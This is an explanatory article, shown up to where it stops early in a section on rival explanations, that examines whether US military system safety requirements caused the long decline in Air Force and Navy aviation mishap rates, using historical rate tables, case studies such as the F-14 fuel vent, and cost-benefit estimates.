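# Did system safety programs reduce US military aviation and missile mishap rates?

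## How mishaps are counted and what system safety requires

System safety is the engineering and management work of finding hazards in a design and removing or controlling them before they cause accidents. The US military began to require it in 1962, first from the companies building its Minuteman nuclear missiles and soon afterwards from the makers of its aircraft. Since the early 1950s, the Air Force and the Navy have cut their rates of serious aircraft accidents by well over 90 percent. In the master's thesis *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety*, Jones (1987), a Navy lieutenant, asked whether the Navy could credit its long decline in major aircraft mishaps to an effective system safety program.

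The effect of system safety on mishap rates is hard to isolate because training, maintenance, accident investigation, engines and airframes all changed while the new requirement was spreading, and any of these changes could also have lowered the rates. William Stieglitz, an engineer and early advocate of system safety, argued in 1946 that manufacturers must build safety into an airplane just as they build in performance and structural strength. But he admitted in the same paper, which the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) quotes, that when an accident does not occur, nobody can prove that a particular design feature prevented it.

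### What the mishap rate counts

The military defines a mishap as an unplanned event that causes injury, death or damage. The definition excludes battle damage, suicide, assault and deliberate vandalism, according to *Military Aviation Safety*, a 2003 Congressional Research Service report. A mishap is Class A, the most serious category, if someone dies or is permanently and totally disabled, an aircraft is destroyed, or the damage reaches a dollar threshold. *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives the current threshold as $2.5 million. The Department of Defense (2009) attributed earlier increases in the threshold to the rising cost of military equipment.

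Raw counts would mislead, because the services fly far more in some years than in others. Analysts therefore divide by flying hours:

**Mishap rate = (Class A flight mishaps ÷ flying hours) × 100,000**

The Congressional Research Service gives the Army's fiscal year 2001 rate as an example. The Army had 24 Class A flight mishaps in 2,067,104 flying hours that year. Dividing mishaps by hours and multiplying by 100,000 gives a rate of 1.16 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flying hours.

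The word "flight" in the formula matters. The Defense Department sorts aircraft mishaps into three groups:

- A **flight mishap** damages an aircraft that the crew was flying or intended to fly.
- A **flight-related mishap** also involves an intended flight, but the aircraft itself escapes reportable damage. The harm is to a person or to other property.
- A **ground mishap** happens when nobody intended to fly, for example while a crew is towing or servicing the aircraft.

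The usual rate counts only the first group, flight mishaps. Including the other groups can raise the rate substantially, as figures from the Naval Safety Command (2026) show. In fiscal year 2025 the Navy had 11 flight mishaps, no flight-related mishaps and one ground mishap with crewed aircraft. Its flight rate was 1.46, and its rate for all aviation mishaps was 1.60. The gap was much wider in fiscal year 2026. As of August 11, the flight rate was 1.29 and the all-aviation rate was 2.09, because the second rate also included three ground mishaps and two involving unmanned aircraft. Comparing rates from different sources therefore requires knowing which mishaps each rate includes.

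These numbers are also small. At the Navy's recent level of flying, one additional accident raises the annual rate by about 0.13, so a jump of three or four tenths from one year to the next may reflect only three more accidents. Differences between neighboring years, or between two aircraft types with few flying hours, are often small enough to be noise, but the long decline from the 1950s is far too large for that.

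The rate also combines mishaps with different causes. A pilot flying a sound aircraft into a hillside counts the same as an engine coming apart in the air, although better engineering is much more directly relevant to the engine failure. A fall in the overall rate alone is therefore not enough to show whether design or flying improved.

### Fly-fix-fly and the alternative

Before the 1960s, designers learned about many dangers from accidents. Engineers call this method "fly-fix-fly," which Jones describes as building the aircraft, flying it, and, if something goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. After an accident, investigators looked for the cause. If the cause was serious and likely to recur, the service ordered a retrofit, a design change to aircraft already in use. Retrofits were expensive, and some took years.

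Fly-fix-fly is slow and costly, but each successful fix removes a proven cause of accidents. A service that did nothing else would still expect an aircraft type to become safer as it aged and the fixes accumulated. This is a large part of why the decline in mishap rates is hard to interpret.

The method also relied heavily on the pilot. According to Jones, designers assumed that a pilot would usually overcome a failure in flight, and they put much of their effort into emergency procedures and equipment to help. Ballistic missiles have no pilot, and after a string of early losses the Air Force concluded that it had to prevent missile accidents through design and wrote its first system safety requirement for missiles.

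System safety looks for hazards earlier, while the aircraft is still mostly on paper and changes are cheap. The Air Force Safety Agency summarizes this newer method as "identify-analyze-control." It formally defines system safety as the use of engineering and management techniques to make a system as safe as possible within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost, from the first design to disposal. The agency thus accepts that safety will sometimes be traded for speed, range, price or schedule.

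Even specialists have disagreed about what system safety work consists of. Jones quotes an Air Force document about a meeting where roughly 50 qualified system safety engineers each had to define the field, and at least 30 had distinctly different ideas of the task. This makes the effect of system safety harder to measure, because two aircraft that both "had a system safety program" may not have had the same kind of program.

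The older method, accident investigation, overlaps with the newer one, system safety. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 6055.07* (2011), the instruction that governs mishap investigation, directs the services to use lessons from past mishaps in developing new systems. For example, an engineer might spot a dangerous fuel line on a drawing because a similar line once caused a fire in an older aircraft. System safety would then prevent a fire by using knowledge from accident investigation, so dividing the credit between them would be somewhat artificial.

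### One hazard, from discovery to acceptance

A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. *A Guide to DoD System Safety Processes and Organizations* (Hormuth, 1977) gives the example of fuel, which is a hazard only when it is in the wrong place.

Jones's thesis gives an example of the process from the CH-47D, a version of the Army's Chinook transport helicopter that can carry loads slung beneath it. The original design had a single hook, which designers replaced with three hooks to hold loads more securely. A system safety engineer then asked what would happen if one hook stuck while the other two opened. The crew would quite probably lose control of the helicopter, and the loose cables might hit the rotor blades, so the change had introduced a new way to lose the aircraft.

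After identifying a hazard, the engineer rates its severity and likelihood. Severity is the worst harm the hazard could plausibly do. Hormuth's scale runs from negligible to catastrophic, and a hazard that can kill the crew or destroy the helicopter is catastrophic. Likelihood, in this example, is how often one hook would stick while the rest released, over the life of a single helicopter or across the whole fleet. Early in a program, engineers usually describe likelihood in words because nobody has failure data yet. They can attach numbers later, as the design settles and test results come in.

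The requirement then sets an order of preference for remedies. Engineers first try to design the hazard out or reduce it to a minimum. If that is impractical, they add a safety device, then a warning device, and only as a last resort a special procedure for the crew. The Chinook's designers were able to take the first course by changing the system so that either all the hooks opened or none did. A warning light or a paragraph in the flight manual would have left the crew to deal with the same failure in the air.

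Some risk nearly always remains. With the new design, for instance, all three hooks might still stay shut when the crew needed to drop the load. A specific office must then accept the remaining risk or send the design back, and the decision moves up the chain of command as the risk increases. Under current Air Force rules for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test organization, only the commander can approve a risk rated high, and the complex must review each such hazard every year.

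The decision to accept a risk can be wrong. Jones describes a helicopter project manager who, to save money, removed a valve meant to stop fuel escaping in a rollover. The project put the valve back after an accident showed it was needed. Formal acceptance also covers only identified hazards, and the Air Force Safety Agency points out that the crew bears the risk from unidentified ones too.

According to the agency, most programs need only one or two system safety staff in the government's program office and four or five at the contractor at the peak of the work. A very large program, such as the B-1B bomber, might have 30 to 40 in all. The contractor's system safety work on the Navy's F-14 fighter cost about $5 million over ten years.

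### When the requirement arrived, and what it applied to

The requirement grew in stages, from one family of missiles to everything the Defense Department buys.

| Date | Document | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| April 1962 | Exhibit 62-41 | Air Force ballistic missiles, beginning with Minuteman |
| September 1963 | MIL-S-38130 | Air Force aircraft, missiles, space systems and electronics |
| June 1966 | MIL-S-38130A | The same systems, with modernization and retrofit added |
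| July 1969 | MIL-STD-882 | All the military services, over a system's whole life |
| September 2023 | MIL-STD-882E, Change 1 | The edition now in force |

The sources disagree on two of these points. One passage in the Air Force Safety Agency's handbook dates Exhibit 62-41 to April 1960, but the handbook's detailed history and Jones both give April 1962, which fits the exhibit's number. Jones also writes that the 1966 specification applied across the Defense Department, but the handbook says MIL-STD-882 extended the requirement to all the services. This second disagreement matters mainly for the Navy, which came under a formal requirement in either 1966 or 1969.

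System safety work did not begin abruptly in either year. The Air Force had set up a flight safety research directorate in 1950, and from 1954 it sponsored conferences where its specialists and industry's discussed the safety of aircraft subsystems, so some manufacturers were probably doing a version of this work before any contract required it. The requirement was also less extensive at first. Exhibit 62-41 already contained hazard categories and the order of preference for remedies, but the graded scale of likelihood and the formal acceptance of risk came only with the first revision of MIL-STD-882, in June 1977. Aircraft designed in 1970 and 1980 therefore came under different versions of the standard.

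Further revisions followed in 1984, 1993 and 2000. The 2000 revision was part of a wider reform of military purchasing and left the choice of methods largely to the contractor. The present edition, MIL-STD-882E, dates from May 2012. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalog of standards, lists the amended version of September 27, 2023 as active and most current. A briefing by DeLuca describes a Pentagon working group whose job is to recommend whether to revise the standard, replace parts of it, or cancel it in favor of a non-government one.

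The standard takes effect when a program office writes it into a contract with a manufacturer. The office chooses which of the standard's tasks to require. If the contract cites the standard but names no tasks, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page for defense purchasing staff. Through these contracts, the government buys a safety plan, hazard analyses, and a record of what the contractor did about each hazard. The standard is a process mandate, meaning that it requires people to do and document safety work but does not set a mishap rate that the finished aircraft must achieve.

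The requirement applies mainly to new designs and major changes to old ones, because it operates through contracts for development and modification. It did not require engineers to analyze every aircraft already in service in 1962 or 1969. A contract signed in 1970 could not prevent crashes until the aircraft had been designed, tested and built, and even then the new type made up only a small part of the fleet. Older designs continued to contribute to the mishap rate until the services retired them. In 1981 the Navy was still flying the F-4 Phantom, which had never had a formal system safety program, on missions somewhat similar to those of the F-14, whose airframe had one.

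## Air Force and Navy mishap rates from the 1950s to 2026

Most of the fall in the Air Force's mishap rate came before the services wrote any system safety requirements. The rate was 44.22 in 1947, when the Air Force became a separate service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents* (2004), it first dropped below 10 in 1959 and below 2 in 1983. The Navy and Marine Corps had a much higher rate than the Air Force in the 1970s and have since closed most of the gap.

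### The Air Force record

Miholick's 1985 study covers the decades in between. It reports that the rate fell from 44 to 8.2 in the 1950s, from 6.3 to 4.0 in the 1960s, and only from 3.0 to 2.9 in the 1970s, before reaching 1.73 in 1983. The 44 is almost certainly the 1947 rate, because Miholick's chart begins in that year. This error exaggerates the decline in the 1950s but makes little difference to the long-run result. The rate stayed above 10 until 1959, so the Air Force's 2006 rate of 0.90 is more than 90 percent below the rate in any year of the early 1950s.

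The best source for the 1975 and 1995 figures is *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996), which the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, prepared after a cluster of fatal crashes in spring 1995. The later figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine, including the articles *USAF's Flying Mishap Rate Is Down* and *Rising Safety*.

| Year | Air Force rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 44.22 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
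| End of the 1950s | 8.2 | Miholick |
| Start of the 1960s | 6.3 | Miholick |
| End of the 1960s | 4.0 | Miholick |
| Start of the 1970s | 3.0 | Miholick |
| 1975 | 2.8 | GAO |
| End of the 1970s | 2.9 | Miholick |
| 1983 | 1.73 | Miholick |
| 1995 | 1.5 | GAO |
| 2002 | 1.48 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2003 | 1.39 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2005 | 1.50 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
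| 2006 | 0.90 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2008 | 1.27 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2009 | 0.80 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2013 | 1.13 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 2014 | 0.44 (preliminary) | Air & Space Forces Magazine |

The decline was fairly steady until 1992 and then stalled. General John Jumper, the Air Force chief of staff, worried in 2002 that the service had reached a plateau, and its safety center called fiscal 2003 another "plateau year" (U.S. Air Force, 2004). Progress had slowed in the other services too. *New Flight Safety Record* (Mehuron, 1998) reported a rate of about 1.5 for the whole military for three years running, even though the 68 Class A mishaps of 1997 were the fewest ever. The count fell while the rate held steady because the services were flying less.

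The record low rate of 0.44 in 2014 did not last. Budget cuts had grounded some aircraft and reduced flying hours, but the rate already accounts for hours flown, so less flying cannot by itself explain the low. The next year the Air Force had 19 Class A flight mishaps, close to the ten-year average of 18.5 reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

In 2024 the Air Force's flight mishap rate was its highest in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The next year the service recorded its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, and preliminary data through late May 2026 suggested a further decline. Across the military, combined flight and ground mishaps fell from 54 in 2024, the most since 2018, to 39 in 2025.

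EurAsian Times gives higher rates for 2024, 1.9 for the Air Force and 1.76 for the Navy. But the Navy's rate for that year in Naval Safety Command (2025) is 1.03 for flight mishaps and 1.15 for all aviation mishaps. The higher numbers evidently come from a different count, so they do not belong in the same series as the rates in the table.

### Rumsfeld's order to halve accidents

In 2002 military accidents killed 82 people and destroyed 63 aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Pentagon's leaders on May 19, 2003, to cut both the number of mishaps and the accident rates by at least half within two years. Unlike MIL-STD-882, which mandates a process, Rumsfeld's order set a result and left a new Defense Safety Oversight Council and several task forces to work out how to achieve it.

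Halving the Air Force's 2002 rate would have brought it to 0.74. In fiscal 2005, the deadline year, the rate was 1.50, slightly higher than when he gave the order.

The improvement came a year late. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward Zero Mishaps* describes fiscal 2006 as the Air Force's best year up to then, with one death in a flight mishap. Air Force accidents had killed 22 people in 2002. According to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2006), the number of destroyed aircraft fell from 19 to eight. Deaths and aircraft losses had therefore fallen by more than half, but the mishap rate was only 39 percent below its 2002 level.

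It is hard to say how much the order contributed. The rate was back up to 1.27 by 2008, fell to 0.80 in 2009 and rose to 1.13 in 2013. With around 20 flight mishaps a year, chance alone can easily move the rate by a fifth in either direction. Of the later years in the table, only 2014 has a rate below Rumsfeld's target.

### The Navy and Marine Corps record

GAO's naval series begins in fiscal 1975, after the Air Force had made most of its improvement. The Navy and Marine Corps together had 158 Class A flight mishaps that year, a rate of 7.3, more than two and a half times the Air Force's. By 1995 the number had fallen to 34 and the rate to 2.2. The recent figures come from Naval Safety Command (2026), which reports the two services separately. Dividing their total mishaps by the flying hours implied by their rates gives an approximate combined rate to compare with GAO's.

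| Fiscal year | Navy | Marine Corps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | | | 7.3 |
| 1995 | | | 2.2 |
| 2006 | 1.51 | 1.86 | |
| 2025 | 1.46 | 1.40 | about 1.4 |
| 2026, to August 25 | 1.36 | 2.70 | about 1.7 |
| Average, 2016 to 2025 | 1.00 | 2.06 | about 1.2 |

On these figures the combined rate has fallen by about 80 percent in fifty years.

Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy's Critical Flight Mishap Rate Highest In 11 Years* (2025) reported 11 Class A flight mishaps in 2025, up from eight the year before. This is weak evidence that naval flying had become more dangerous. If the underlying rate had stayed at the previous ten years' average of 0.99 and mishaps happened independently, the Navy would still have 11 or more flight mishaps in about one year out of seven at its 2025 level of flying.

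Marine Corps rates vary even more because the Marines fly far fewer hours. They had ten flight mishaps in fiscal 2017, none in 2021 and one in 2024. A single mishap now changes their annual rate by about half a point, so the 2026 rate of 2.70, based on five mishaps, is not far from their usual level.

The most recent numbers also change after publication. On November 4, 2025, Naval Safety Command listed 14 Navy aviation mishaps of all kinds for fiscal year 2025. PBS's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) compared that figure with eight for 2024. Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* reported a near doubling and noted that several of the accidents had happened during combat operations. By August 2026, the command listed 12 for 2025 and nine for 2024, an increase of a third instead of a near doubling.

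The 2021 count also fell. Flying (2021) reported a dozen Navy flight mishaps for that year, and the current figure is nine. This is probably because officials have to classify some accidents before they know the final repair bill. An alarming first count is worth checking again a year later.

### Whether the damage threshold explains the decline

The Defense Department has raised the dollar threshold for a Class A mishap at least four times.

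| Damage that makes a mishap Class A | When it applied |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | Before 1982 |
| $500,000 | From 1982 |
| $1 million | By 1995, and still in 2006 |
| $2 million | By 2014 |
| $2.5 million | By 2021, and still in 2026 |

Each increase in the damage threshold removes some accidents from the count without making anyone safer. A landing accident that did $300,000 of damage was a Class A mishap in 1981 but not in 1983. The threshold matters only when the aircraft is not destroyed and nobody is killed or permanently disabled.

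The 1982 threshold increase is the most suspicious, since the Air Force's mishap rate first dropped below 2 a year later. Miholick found that the new threshold had not caused the drop.

Aircraft losses and deaths offer a separate check because no threshold affects them. GAO published the rates in the first row below, along with the mishap rates for each service. The other rates are GAO's counts divided by the flying hours implied by its mishap rates.

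| Per 100,000 flying hours, fiscal 1975 to 1995 | Class A flight mishaps | Destroyed aircraft | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 4.3 to 1.5 | 3.1 to 1.3 | 4 to 1.7 |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 7.3 to 2.2 | 5.4 to 2.0 | 4.8 to 1.1 |
| Air Force | 2.8 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 1.4 | 4.0 to 2.5 |

For the military as a whole, the mishap rate fell by 65 percent, and the rates of destroyed aircraft and deaths each fell by about 58 percent. If the mishap rate had also fallen by about 58 percent, it would have been 1.8 in 1995 instead of 1.5. The higher thresholds may account for that difference, but the rest of the decline was real. The naval figures support the same conclusion, with large falls on all three measures.

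By GAO's count, the Air Force lost 52 aircraft in 1975 and 29 in 1995, but it also flew about 40 percent fewer hours, so its loss rate hardly changed. Taken at face value, these figures mean that nearly all of the improvement in its mishap rate over those twenty years came from fewer accidents that damaged an aircraft without destroying it. A higher damage threshold can remove such accidents from the count.

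The figure of 52 destroyed aircraft is somewhat doubtful, however, because GAO reports the same number for the Army that year. The Army had 52 Class A mishaps, so every one of them would have to have destroyed an aircraft. One of the two figures may be a copying error, although GAO's total of 221 destroyed aircraft includes both. The Air Force's death rate did fall by more than a third, but that rate depends heavily on whether a crowded transport crashes.

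The decline is clear over the whole period. StrategyPage reports roughly 1,500 accidents in 1947, about a third of which destroyed an aircraft. Combined with the 1947 mishap rate, that implies roughly 15 destroyed aircraft per 100,000 flying hours. The same calculation for 2006 gives 0.4. The rate of aircraft losses therefore fell by about 97 percent, and the mishap rate fell by 98 percent.

This comparison also deals with an older problem of definition. In the 1950s the Air Force counted "major accidents," which could be quite small. The *United States Air Force Statistical Digest, Fiscal Year 1954* lists one involving a T-34 training aircraft that cost $5,049, or around $60,000 in today's money. The rates from those years therefore include many accidents that would not be Class A mishaps now, which makes the early decline look somewhat steeper than it was.

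### Repair costs and the mix of aircraft

When a damage threshold stays fixed, inflation pushes more mishaps above it. If repair costs rise by 3 percent a year, a repair that cost $800,000 in 1995 would cost about $1.1 million in 2006. The threshold was $1 million in both years, so the same damage would have counted as a Class A mishap only in 2006. More complex aircraft have the same effect, since a dent in an expensive component can cost more to repair than an old trainer was worth.

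The Air Force's figures are consistent with this. It had 32 Class A flight mishaps and lost 29 aircraft in 1995, had 19 and lost eight in 2006, and had 17 and lost eight in 2009. Between 1995 and 2006, the Class A mishap rate fell by 40 percent, but the rate of destroyed aircraft fell by about 70 percent, so the Class A rate alone understates how much the Air Force improved in those years. Some of the difference may be due to crews bringing home aircraft they would once have lost.

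The mix of aircraft affects the overall mishap rate because some types crash much more often than others. In 2002 the Air Force's overall rate was 1.48, but the rate was 2.16 for fighters and attack aircraft and 15.74 for helicopters. The helicopter rate was unusually high that year. It fell to 5.96 in 2003, which was still about four times the 2002 rate for the whole service.

If a service's fighters had a mishap rate of 2.5, its transports had a rate of 0.5, and each type flew half the hours, the service's overall rate would be 1.5. Cutting the fighters' share of hours to 30 percent would lower the overall rate to 1.1 without making either type safer.

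The Air Force's mix of aircraft has changed. Fighters, including the T-33 jet trainer that the *Digest* lists with them, accounted for about two-thirds of its 2,046 major accidents in fiscal 1954. More recently, some flying has moved to remotely piloted aircraft, whose accidents the Air Force counts separately. In fiscal 2015 it had 16 Class A mishaps with these aircraft, nearly as many as its 19 flight mishaps with crewed ones.

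Changes in the mix of aircraft cannot account for most of the long decline. Fighters had a rate of 2.54 in 2003, so even if the Air Force had flown only fighters that year, its rate would have been less than a third of the 8.2 that its whole fleet, transports included, recorded at the end of the 1950s. The mix could matter more for the period since the late 1970s, when the whole fleet's rate was 2.9, not much higher than the fighters' rate in 2003.

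## The case for crediting system safety programs

Supporters argue that system safety programs prevent accidents by removing hazards from a design before anyone flies it, and that the savings far exceed the cost. F. Ronald Frola and C. O. Miller made the argument most fully in *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition* (1984), a study for the Logistics Management Institute, a Pentagon research contractor. They estimated that military aviation accidents, together with safety changes to existing aircraft, cost more than $1 billion a year. The accidents also took over 200 lives and 200 aircraft annually. Frola and Miller argued that better system safety work could reduce those losses.

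By the end of 1968, the US had lost more airplanes and helicopters in Southeast Asia to accidents (2,540) than to enemy action (2,228), according to Defense Department figures that Jones cites.

### How an early catch is supposed to prevent an accident

Supporters argue that system safety programs prevent accidents by catching hazards early. Banas (1977) describes how this works in *The State of the Science of System Safety*, a thesis prepared for the command that buys the Navy's aircraft. A safety engineer finds a hazard while the aircraft is still being designed, the project's managers agree to an inexpensive change in the drawings, and the change prevents an accident. The Naval Safety Center later made the same argument on its web page *System Safety Approach to Acquisition Risk and Cost Management*, and warned that hazards found late can also delay a program.

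The cost of late changes is the best-documented part of this argument. The Air Force Safety Agency estimates that 66 safety changes to the F-14 cost at least $110 million between 1973 and 1982, or about $1.7 million each. For the F-15, 35 safety changes cost about $40 million, counting only the engineering change proposals. The agency concludes that safety modifications add at least 15 to 20 percent to the reported cost of accidents.

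The rest of the process is harder to document. Hazards that are found are not always fixed, and contractors told Banas that they could do nothing about some deficiencies because the budget for engineering changes was too small. When a hazard is fixed, the accidents this prevents cannot be observed. Frola and Miller acknowledged this difficulty and thought it explained why project managers, facing immediate costs and deadlines, so easily put off spending on safety.

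### The F-14's fuel vent

Banas's main example comes from the Navy's F-14 fighter in early 1972. A few weeks before a prototype was due to fire a live missile, a safety engineer at the contractor analyzed the planned test and found that a designer had assumed the wrong missile path when placing a fuel vent. The missile's exhaust would have reached the vent, ignited the fuel system and blown up the aircraft.

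Banas uses this case to explain why ordinary engineering checks are not enough. The vent was reliable, easy to maintain and well made, so specialists in reliability, maintenance and quality could each have approved it. They might have noticed the hazard, but finding it was not their job. System safety engineers focus on safety "by choice, not chance," as Banas puts it.

He then works out what the catch was worth:

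| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated production price of the aircraft saved | $14,000,000 |
| Cost of finding hazards: 14 years of labor at $20,000 a year, plus 100 percent overhead | $560,000 |
| Net benefit, as Banas prints it | $13,540,000 |
| Net benefit, correctly subtracted | $13,440,000 |

The arithmetic slip hardly matters. The calculation overstates the net savings by leaving out the cost of fixing hazards. But it also understates them, because it puts no value on the pilot's life and sets against this one catch the cost of finding all 133 critical or catastrophic hazards that the contractor reported over three and a half years. Even after subtracting the cost of the contractor's entire ten-year safety program, about $5 million, saving the one aircraft would leave a surplus of $9 million.

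Banas's claim that the catch "positively" saved an aircraft is too strong, because nobody fired the missile with the vent in its original position. A later accident shows that such predictions could be wrong. Purvis (2001), a test pilot for Grumman, the F-14's manufacturer, describes firing a Sparrow missile from an F-14 on June 20, 1973, to check that it would clear the aircraft. Raytheon, which made the missile, had predicted two feet of clearance, and Grumman's wind-tunnel tests supported the prediction. But the missile came out tumbling and the aircraft caught fire. Purvis and his radar officer ejected 39 seconds after the launch.

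This accident supports Banas's case in one respect, because it shows that firing a missile really could destroy an F-14. If the Navy had discovered the misplaced vent through the live firing in 1972, it would have lost a prototype and perhaps its crew. But the designers would presumably then have moved the vent on every later aircraft, so finding it earlier probably prevented the loss of about one aircraft and its crew, rather than a long series of accidents across the fleet.

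Fixing the other 132 hazards could have been worth more in total. If the project fixed all 133, and each would otherwise have had a 1 percent chance of destroying one aircraft, the fixes would have saved 1.33 aircraft on average. Those aircraft would have been worth about $18.6 million, nearly four times the cost of the contractor's program. Both assumptions are only illustrations, because Banas reports how many hazards the contractor found but not how many the project fixed or how likely each was to cause a crash. He considered the benefit of the other 132 incalculable and left it out of his sum.

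The F-14 program also missed hazards. Jones describes a part in the radar's cooling system that could fail and spray fluid onto hot surfaces or electrical equipment, starting a fire in flight. The Navy lost $12.8 million in accidents before anyone identified and corrected the problem, and investigators suspected it in two other unexplained losses.

Jones argues that more emphasis on system safety would have caught the leak during development. She calls the F-14's program "modest" and notes that the Navy had no system safety experts of its own available to help. She may be right, but this kind of argument is hard to test. No accident could count against system safety if every missed hazard is taken as evidence that the program needed more of it, while every hazard caught is taken as evidence that it works.

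### Catches on other aircraft

Frola and Miller give four more examples. One is the cargo hooks on the Army's CH-47D helicopter, where a single stuck hook could have made the aircraft uncontrollable. The other three are:

- **F-18 fighter.** Ducts on this aircraft carry bleed air, which is hot compressed air taken from the engines to run other equipment. Someone proposed allowing a higher temperature in the ducts. A system safety engineer persuaded the program's managers that this would increase the risk of fire. The engineer also pointed out that they could avoid a similar hazard by making sure the shutoff valve closed whenever it lost power.
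- **B-52 bomber.** During a modification to carry cruise missiles, an engineer asked what would happen if the front attachments released a missile but the rear ones did not. Parts of the pylon, the structure holding the missile under the wing, would tear away with it. They would severely damage the wing and possibly the tail. The designers changed the system.
- **PAVE LOW helicopter.** An engineer found that a loss of voltage in one radar circuit would command the helicopter to fly at zero altitude, without warning the pilot. The RF-4C reconnaissance jet and the A-7D attack jet used the same system, so he contacted those programs too. All of these aircraft quickly stopped flying certain low-level missions until engineers had corrected the problem.

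The credit that system safety deserves for these catches depends on what would have happened without it. If a test engineer would have found the same hazard a month later, the safety engineer saved only a little time and money. Frola and Miller say the hazards in their examples would otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer.

That claim is most convincing for PAVE LOW. Two other types of aircraft already used the radar system, and their designers, testers and pilots had apparently not recognized the danger. The claim is also plausible for the B-52 and the CH-47D, where the danger came from one attachment sticking while the others released. A routine test would probably have missed this unless someone had thought to make one attachment fail on purpose.

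The F-18 example is weaker. A proposal to run hot ducts at a higher temperature has an obvious connection to fire, so another engineer might well have objected.

Even a hazard that everyone else would have missed might never have caused an accident. The radar circuit might have kept its voltage, or lost power only when the helicopter was at a safe height. The examples show that system safety engineers found real design faults, but not how many crashes they prevented.

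### Who chose the examples

All of these examples come from people who wanted the military to do more system safety work. Miller had been writing about the subject since at least 1966, and Banas was a licensed system safety engineer. The examples may still be true, but people with a professional interest in system safety had little reason to look for programs that spent millions and found nothing important.

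All of the examples except the fuel vent, which comes from Banas, also depend on one study, by Frola and Miller. Jones's thesis and the Air Force Safety Agency's handbook both include the F-18, B-52 and PAVE LOW cases, but both took them from that study, so they don't independently confirm it.

Frola and Miller reply that nobody formally recorded successes or failures, so they had to rely on individual cases. They also give examples of what happened when managers did not take a safety engineer's advice or did not ask for it. One is the helicopter fuel valve that a manager removed to save money and restored after an accident. In another, designers changed an airplane without a system safety review in order to reduce its cost, and the new configuration caused an accident. These cases are useful because the accidents actually happened. But they too were selected, and managers may have rejected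 many other recommendations without any accident following.

Supporters also point to whole projects with good safety records. Frola and Miller praised NASA's human spaceflight program, which had made safety a priority for its top managers after the Apollo fire, and wrote that its "no accidents" policy worked. Two years after they wrote this, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart and killed its crew. Jones says in a footnote that an ineffective safety program was partly responsible. The shuttle had flown only a couple of dozen times before the accident, so its clean record was weak evidence that the risk was low.

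Jones's other example, the Rotor Systems Research Aircraft, has the same problem. The chief engineer of this joint NASA and Army project credited its lack of accidents to careful safety planning. But the project built only two aircraft, so it could easily have avoided an accident by luck.

Supporters note that, among larger fleets, the F-14 and F-18 had lower accident rates than the older F-4. However, the Air Force Safety Agency warns that its comparison of the F-14 and F-4 does not "prove" that system safety was the reason.

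### What a program must save to pay for itself

A system safety program has to prevent very few aircraft losses to pay for itself. Frola and Miller put the cost of system safety for a major aircraft at $5 million to $10 million over ten years. The break-even number of losses is that cost divided by the price of one aircraft.

| Aircraft | Price of one | Losses prevented to cover $5 million | Losses prevented to cover $10 million |
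|---|---|---|---|
| AH-64 attack helicopter | $15 million | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| F-18 fighter | $25 million | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B-1B bomber | $200 million | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Even at the higher cost, a B-1B program would be worth the money if it had a 5 percent chance of saving one bomber. A skeptic could therefore doubt most of the claims that such programs caught hazards and still agree that the Air Force should pay for the work.

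The calculation leaves out some costs, though. Safety engineers may recommend changes that add weight, delay the project or reduce performance. Programs also spend the money years before they produce any savings. Jones cites a discount rate of 10 percent a year, which the federal government prescribed at the time for judging proposed regulations. At that rate, saving a $25 million F-18 ten years after spending the money would be worth about $9.6 million, slightly less than the cost of the more expensive program. Saving one fighter might therefore not cover a program's cost, although saving one B-1B still easily would.

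The Naval Safety Center made a stronger claim in November 1986, when it asked the Chief of Naval Operations for more system safety funding. It estimated that an effective program would save at least four times what it cost, usually by avoiding engineering changes that cost $1 million or more each. It also complained that the Navy was starting programs too late and using untrained staff.

To achieve that return, a $5 million program would have to avoid 20 changes at $1 million each, or 12 at the F-14's average of $1.7 million. Twelve is believable for a program that found 133 serious hazards, but the F-14 still needed 66 safety changes after development, and nobody recorded how many more it would have needed without the program.

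The 4 to 1 estimate is plausible but poorly supported. It came from an office that was asking for money, and Jones repeats it without a supporting calculation. She had hoped to measure the return herself, but she could not find out what contractors had spent because aircraft contracts did not list system safety as a separate expense. She concluded that determining an exact ratio would require further analysis, though she thought saving one expensive aircraft could pay for a program.

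Banas also acknowledged that no technique existed for measuring the benefits of a safety program, and that most estimates of the cost of accidents that never happened were "arguable and indefensible." He treated the fuel vent as a rare exception. The Air Force Safety Agency argues that indirect evidence can still be useful if it passes a test of reasonableness, and that waiting for crashes to reveal design faults is unacceptable on economic, political and ethical grounds.

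Those are good reasons to pay for system safety, but they do not establish that it caused much of the decline in mishap rates. Jones cites planning figures from the 1960s that imply a force of 216 aircraft would lose 33 to accidents over five years. She also reports that a fighter cost more than $24 million in the 1980s. At that price, preventing one of those losses would repay a $10 million program more than twice over, before discounting, but would reduce aircraft losses by only 3 percent.

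## The case for crediting training, technology and accident investigation

The main rival view is that the services made flying safer by training pilots better, standardizing how people flew and repaired aircraft, buying better equipment and learning from crashes. The most detailed evidence comes from the Navy and Marine Corps. *Six Amazing Years* (Dunn, 2011) reports that in 1954 they had almost 55 major mishaps per 100,000 flying hours and lost 776 aircraft and 535 aviators. Between the start of 1958 and the end of 1963, they cut the mishap rate by more than half. The first formal system safety requirement reached the Navy at least two years after that.

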